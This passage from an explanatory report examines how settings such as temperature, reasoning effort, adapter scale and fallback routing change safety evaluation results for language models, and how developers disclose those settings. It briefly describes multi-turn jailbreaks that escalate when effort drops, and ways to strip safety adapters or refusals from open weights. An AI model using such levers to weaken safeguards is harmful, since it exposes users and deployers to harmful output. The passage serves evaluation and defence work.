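
These restrictions make a sweep smaller. For GPT-6.1 Terra, five temperatures and all six effort settings give only ten operating points, five with reasoning off and one at each of the other effort levels, instead of 30.

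Effort is the main setting that remains open, and it has so few levels that a provider could publish a safety result for each one. The results would need updating with every model, because the names of the levels don't have a fixed meaning. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises developers to test the effort levels again on their own evaluations instead of keeping an old setting. Thinking is also off by default in Claude Opus 4.8 but on by default in Opus 5, so a developer who relies on the default and changes only the model's name in their code also turns thinking on.

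The operating point can also change during a conversation. OpenAI lets developers raise or lower GPT-6's effort partway through, for example lowering it for routine follow-up questions. If an evaluator runs multi-turn jailbreaks with effort fixed at high, the result doesn't cover a product that answers the first question at high effort and the rest at low effort. A jailbreak that builds up to its harmful request would make that request when the product is running at low effort.

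Developers can also choose what happens after a refusal. Claude Opus 5 has classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests, and an optional setting sends refused requests to another model, which can be Claude Opus 4.8 for this category. The second model may refuse too, but with this setting on, a refusal rate measured on Opus 5 alone doesn't show how often users are refused.

A restriction is easy to miss when another company forwards the request. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for that model, whereas Anthropic's API returns an error for Opus 5. An evaluator who requested temperature 0 through OpenRouter would see no error and might publish results from the default temperature labelled "temperature 0".

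No company can enforce a range of settings on a model whose weights anyone can download. A user can set a safety adapter's scale to 0, steer the model towards compliance or train its refusals away. Even if the developer merges the adapter into the weights, anyone with the original weights can undo the merge. By contrast, OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so its customers can't retrain it.

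For an open model, a range claim is advice to deployers who want the protection. It is still useful because some failures are honest mistakes, like entering an adapter scale that already includes a built-in factor. But it offers no protection against someone who wants harmful output, so a developer deciding whether to release the weights should judge the model with the intervention off.

Many deployers rent an open model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. The hosting company can restrict its customers to a range of settings, even though the developer can't. But a customer who dislikes the range can take the same weights to another company.

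### A rule that checks every smaller scale

Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, describe a rule that comes close to a range claim. They trained adapters to make language models better at logic problems. Such an adapter can also make a model fail problems that it used to solve, and they wanted this to happen on no more than 10% of those problems. The rule chooses a scale for each adapter as follows:

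1. Run the model with the adapter at scales of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a set of calibration problems, kept apart from the final test.
2. At each scale, calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of previously solved problems that the model now fails.
3. Accept a scale only if the bound is at most 10% there and at every smaller nonzero scale.
4. Use the largest accepted scale, or 0 if no scale passes.

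Step 2 uses the Wilson bound, which is the highest true rate that would still be compatible with the observed one. With n previously solved problems, a scale meets the 10% limit if the observed failure rate is no higher than

0.10 − z × √(0.10 × 0.90 / n)

where z depends on how much confidence the evaluator wants. The rule applies a Bonferroni correction for the four scales. If the overall chance of error is 5%, each bound may be wrong 1.25% of the time, which makes z about 2.24. With 500 problems, a scale would then pass only if the model failed no more than 7.0% of them.

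The researchers applied the rule to 24 trained adapters from eight combinations of task, model and search budget. The search budget was the number of answers (four or eight) that the original model sampled per problem to find training examples. The rule selected a scale of 1 for 17 adapters, 0.75 for six and 0.5 for one. At these scales, accuracy was on average 8 percentage points higher than without an adapter. The rule's advantage over a fixed scale of 0.75 was only 0.38 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

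Without the rule, four of the 24 adapters exceeded the 10% limit on the final test. With it, one still did, at 10.11%, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The failure was narrow. The final tests contained between 277 and 1,050 previously solved problems, so a rate near 10% has a standard error of 0.9 to 1.8 points, and the adapter's true rate could easily be below the limit. One failure is also roughly consistent with the error rate the method allows. The correction covers the four scales of a single adapter, and if each adapter has up to a 5% chance of passing wrongly, 24 adapters would produce up to 1.2 failures on average. To make a claim about all 24 adapters together, the researchers would have had to correct for 96 comparisons. With 500 problems, the highest rate that passes would then be about 5.6% instead of 7.0%.

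The rule limits lost performance and doesn't measure harm, but a developer could adapt it by counting harmful answers instead of newly failed problems. For an adapter trained for some other purpose, such as coding, the rule's direction can stay the same, because scale 0 restores the original model's refusals. For a safety adapter, scale 0 is the dangerous end of the range, so the direction has to be reversed: a scale passes only if every larger scale up to a stated maximum also passes. In the invented table, M passes at 1.25, 1 and 0.75 and fails at 0.5, so 0.75 would be the lowest scale a deployer could use. If no scale passes under the reversed rule, the only safe choice is not to deploy the model, because switching the adapter off makes it more harmful.

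### Lock the setting, publish a range or test the default

A provider that locks a setting only has to show that a safety result holds at the locked value, and customers can't weaken the protection by accident. But the lock also restricts people with good reasons to change the setting. If temperature is locked, a novelist can't raise it for more varied text, and an evaluator can't use greedy decoding to get repeatable results. When the model reasons, OpenAI's restriction removes access to both temperature and token probabilities. Outside researchers could have used those probabilities to estimate rare failures. A lock also doesn't prevent repeated sampling, since a user can still send the same prompt a hundred times.

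Locking an intervention at full strength can backfire when deployers have alternatives. In the invented table, a company that needs the model to complete 86% of tasks can't use M at scale 1, where the model completes 84%. If the supplier offers only "on" and "off", the company will choose "off" or look for another model. If the supplier published a range of scales, the company could run M at 0.75, and the model would give harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests instead of 40%.

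A published range takes a lot of testing, especially when settings interact. If a supplier allows five adapter scales, four temperatures and three effort levels, the range contains 60 operating points. Publishing the results also shows attackers which permitted setting is weakest, although anyone who can change the setting could find that out by trial and error.

There is a reasonable case for testing only the default settings. Many deployers probably never change them, and the money saved can pay for more varied prompts. Xie and colleagues made roughly this choice. They rewrote each of SORRY-Bench's instructions in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, other languages and simple codes, which added 8,800 prompts. Rewording the prompts had a clear effect on refusals, unlike the switch to greedy decoding.

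A model may not have a single default setting. Two coding tools can run the same model at different effort levels, and a new version can turn thinking on for requests that used to run without it. A test at default settings supports a claim only about those settings, and a developer who presents the result as a fact about the model in general will mislead readers.

The best option depends mainly on who runs the model. A company that hosts its own model can lock the settings that few customers need and test every value of the others, which takes about five tests for the effort setting. The developer of an open model can't lock anything, so the most useful thing to publish is all the results, including those with the intervention off. Testing only the default makes sense for a setting that earlier sweeps have shown to make little difference to the same kind of intervention and attack.

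### What developers disclose

Even when a developer claims a result for only one combination of settings, it has to state what those settings were. Researchers have proposed several standard formats for reporting evaluations, but only some include deployment settings.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on the problems of evaluation reports and designed a one-page summary for each model. They ask developers to give the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for every capability result, and to report safety results in a similar way. Their sample cards have no column for temperature or any other sampling setting, though a developer could mention one in the footnotes. Of the three models they tried to describe, they found no safety scores for Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemini Flash 2.0, and only a single average over six safety datasets for OLMo 2.

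*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) does treat temperature as essential. Despite the similar name, it is a separate project that collects published results in a database and flags what is missing. For a test to be repeatable, it requires at least the temperature and the maximum output length, plus a few extra fields for AI agents. The researchers checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found no temperature for 93.9% and no maximum length for 95.6%.

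The database held results from both the developer and an independent evaluator for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In these pairs, the developers had filled in none of the basic fields, while the independent evaluators had filled in 16.6% on average. Some of the missing values may exist in an appendix that never reached the database, but a deployer comparing models would also have difficulty finding them.

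In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. If the reports omit their settings, a reader can't tell whether such a gap comes from temperature, the prompts or chance.

Reuel and colleagues chose not to set a pass mark or rank developers, so the only pressure on a developer is that readers can see what its report leaves out. Their reporting minimum also suits older models better than some current ones. It includes temperature, which developers can't set for GPT-6 Astra, but omits reasoning effort, which they can set. It also omits adapter scale and steering strength. A report could therefore meet the minimum without disclosing the setting that most affects its safety result.

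### Benchmark conventions and official guidance

Many benchmarks fix the temperature at or near zero, usually to keep results consistent. In a GitHub discussion titled *Set Model Temperature to 0 for Consistent Leaderboard Results*, a contributor pointed out that the temperature of 0.7 used for a leaderboard of models' ability to call software functions added randomness to the results. One maintainer suggested about 0.1 and warned that the change would alter every number on the leaderboard, and they eventually chose 0. Greedy decoding also takes less compute, since it usually needs only one answer per prompt.

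Greedy decoding is a good convention for ranking models on capability, where randomness is mostly a nuisance. In a safety test, however, it removes randomness that users will experience and hides harmful answers that a model gives one time in twenty. Most unlearning tests follow this convention, but not all refusal benchmarks do, so a deployer who reads one result of each kind may be looking at results from two different decoding settings.

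Governments have begun to give advice on recording settings. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released draft voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, and in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* it asked for comments by the end of March. A group of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, built on that draft in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives evaluators this advice on settings:

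- Record and justify the temperature, top-p and top-k.
- Report the reasoning effort next to the results.
- Name the company that served the model, since different companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.
- State whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and why.
- Keep full logs with the model version and all the settings.

The Network also warns that answers vary even at temperature zero.

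All of this would improve safety reports, but the guidance is mainly about capability tests. The Network explicitly leaves out tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Safety evaluators can still record the same settings, but part of the advice could mislead if applied to safety unchanged. For capability tests, the Network encourages evaluators to tune settings such as reasoning effort until the model shows what it can do. A safety evaluator who tuned the settings to minimize harmful answers would report a rate that most deployers won't get. The Network's advice on summary statistics fits safety better. It suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk, and the worst case has to include the worst setting the deployer is free to choose.
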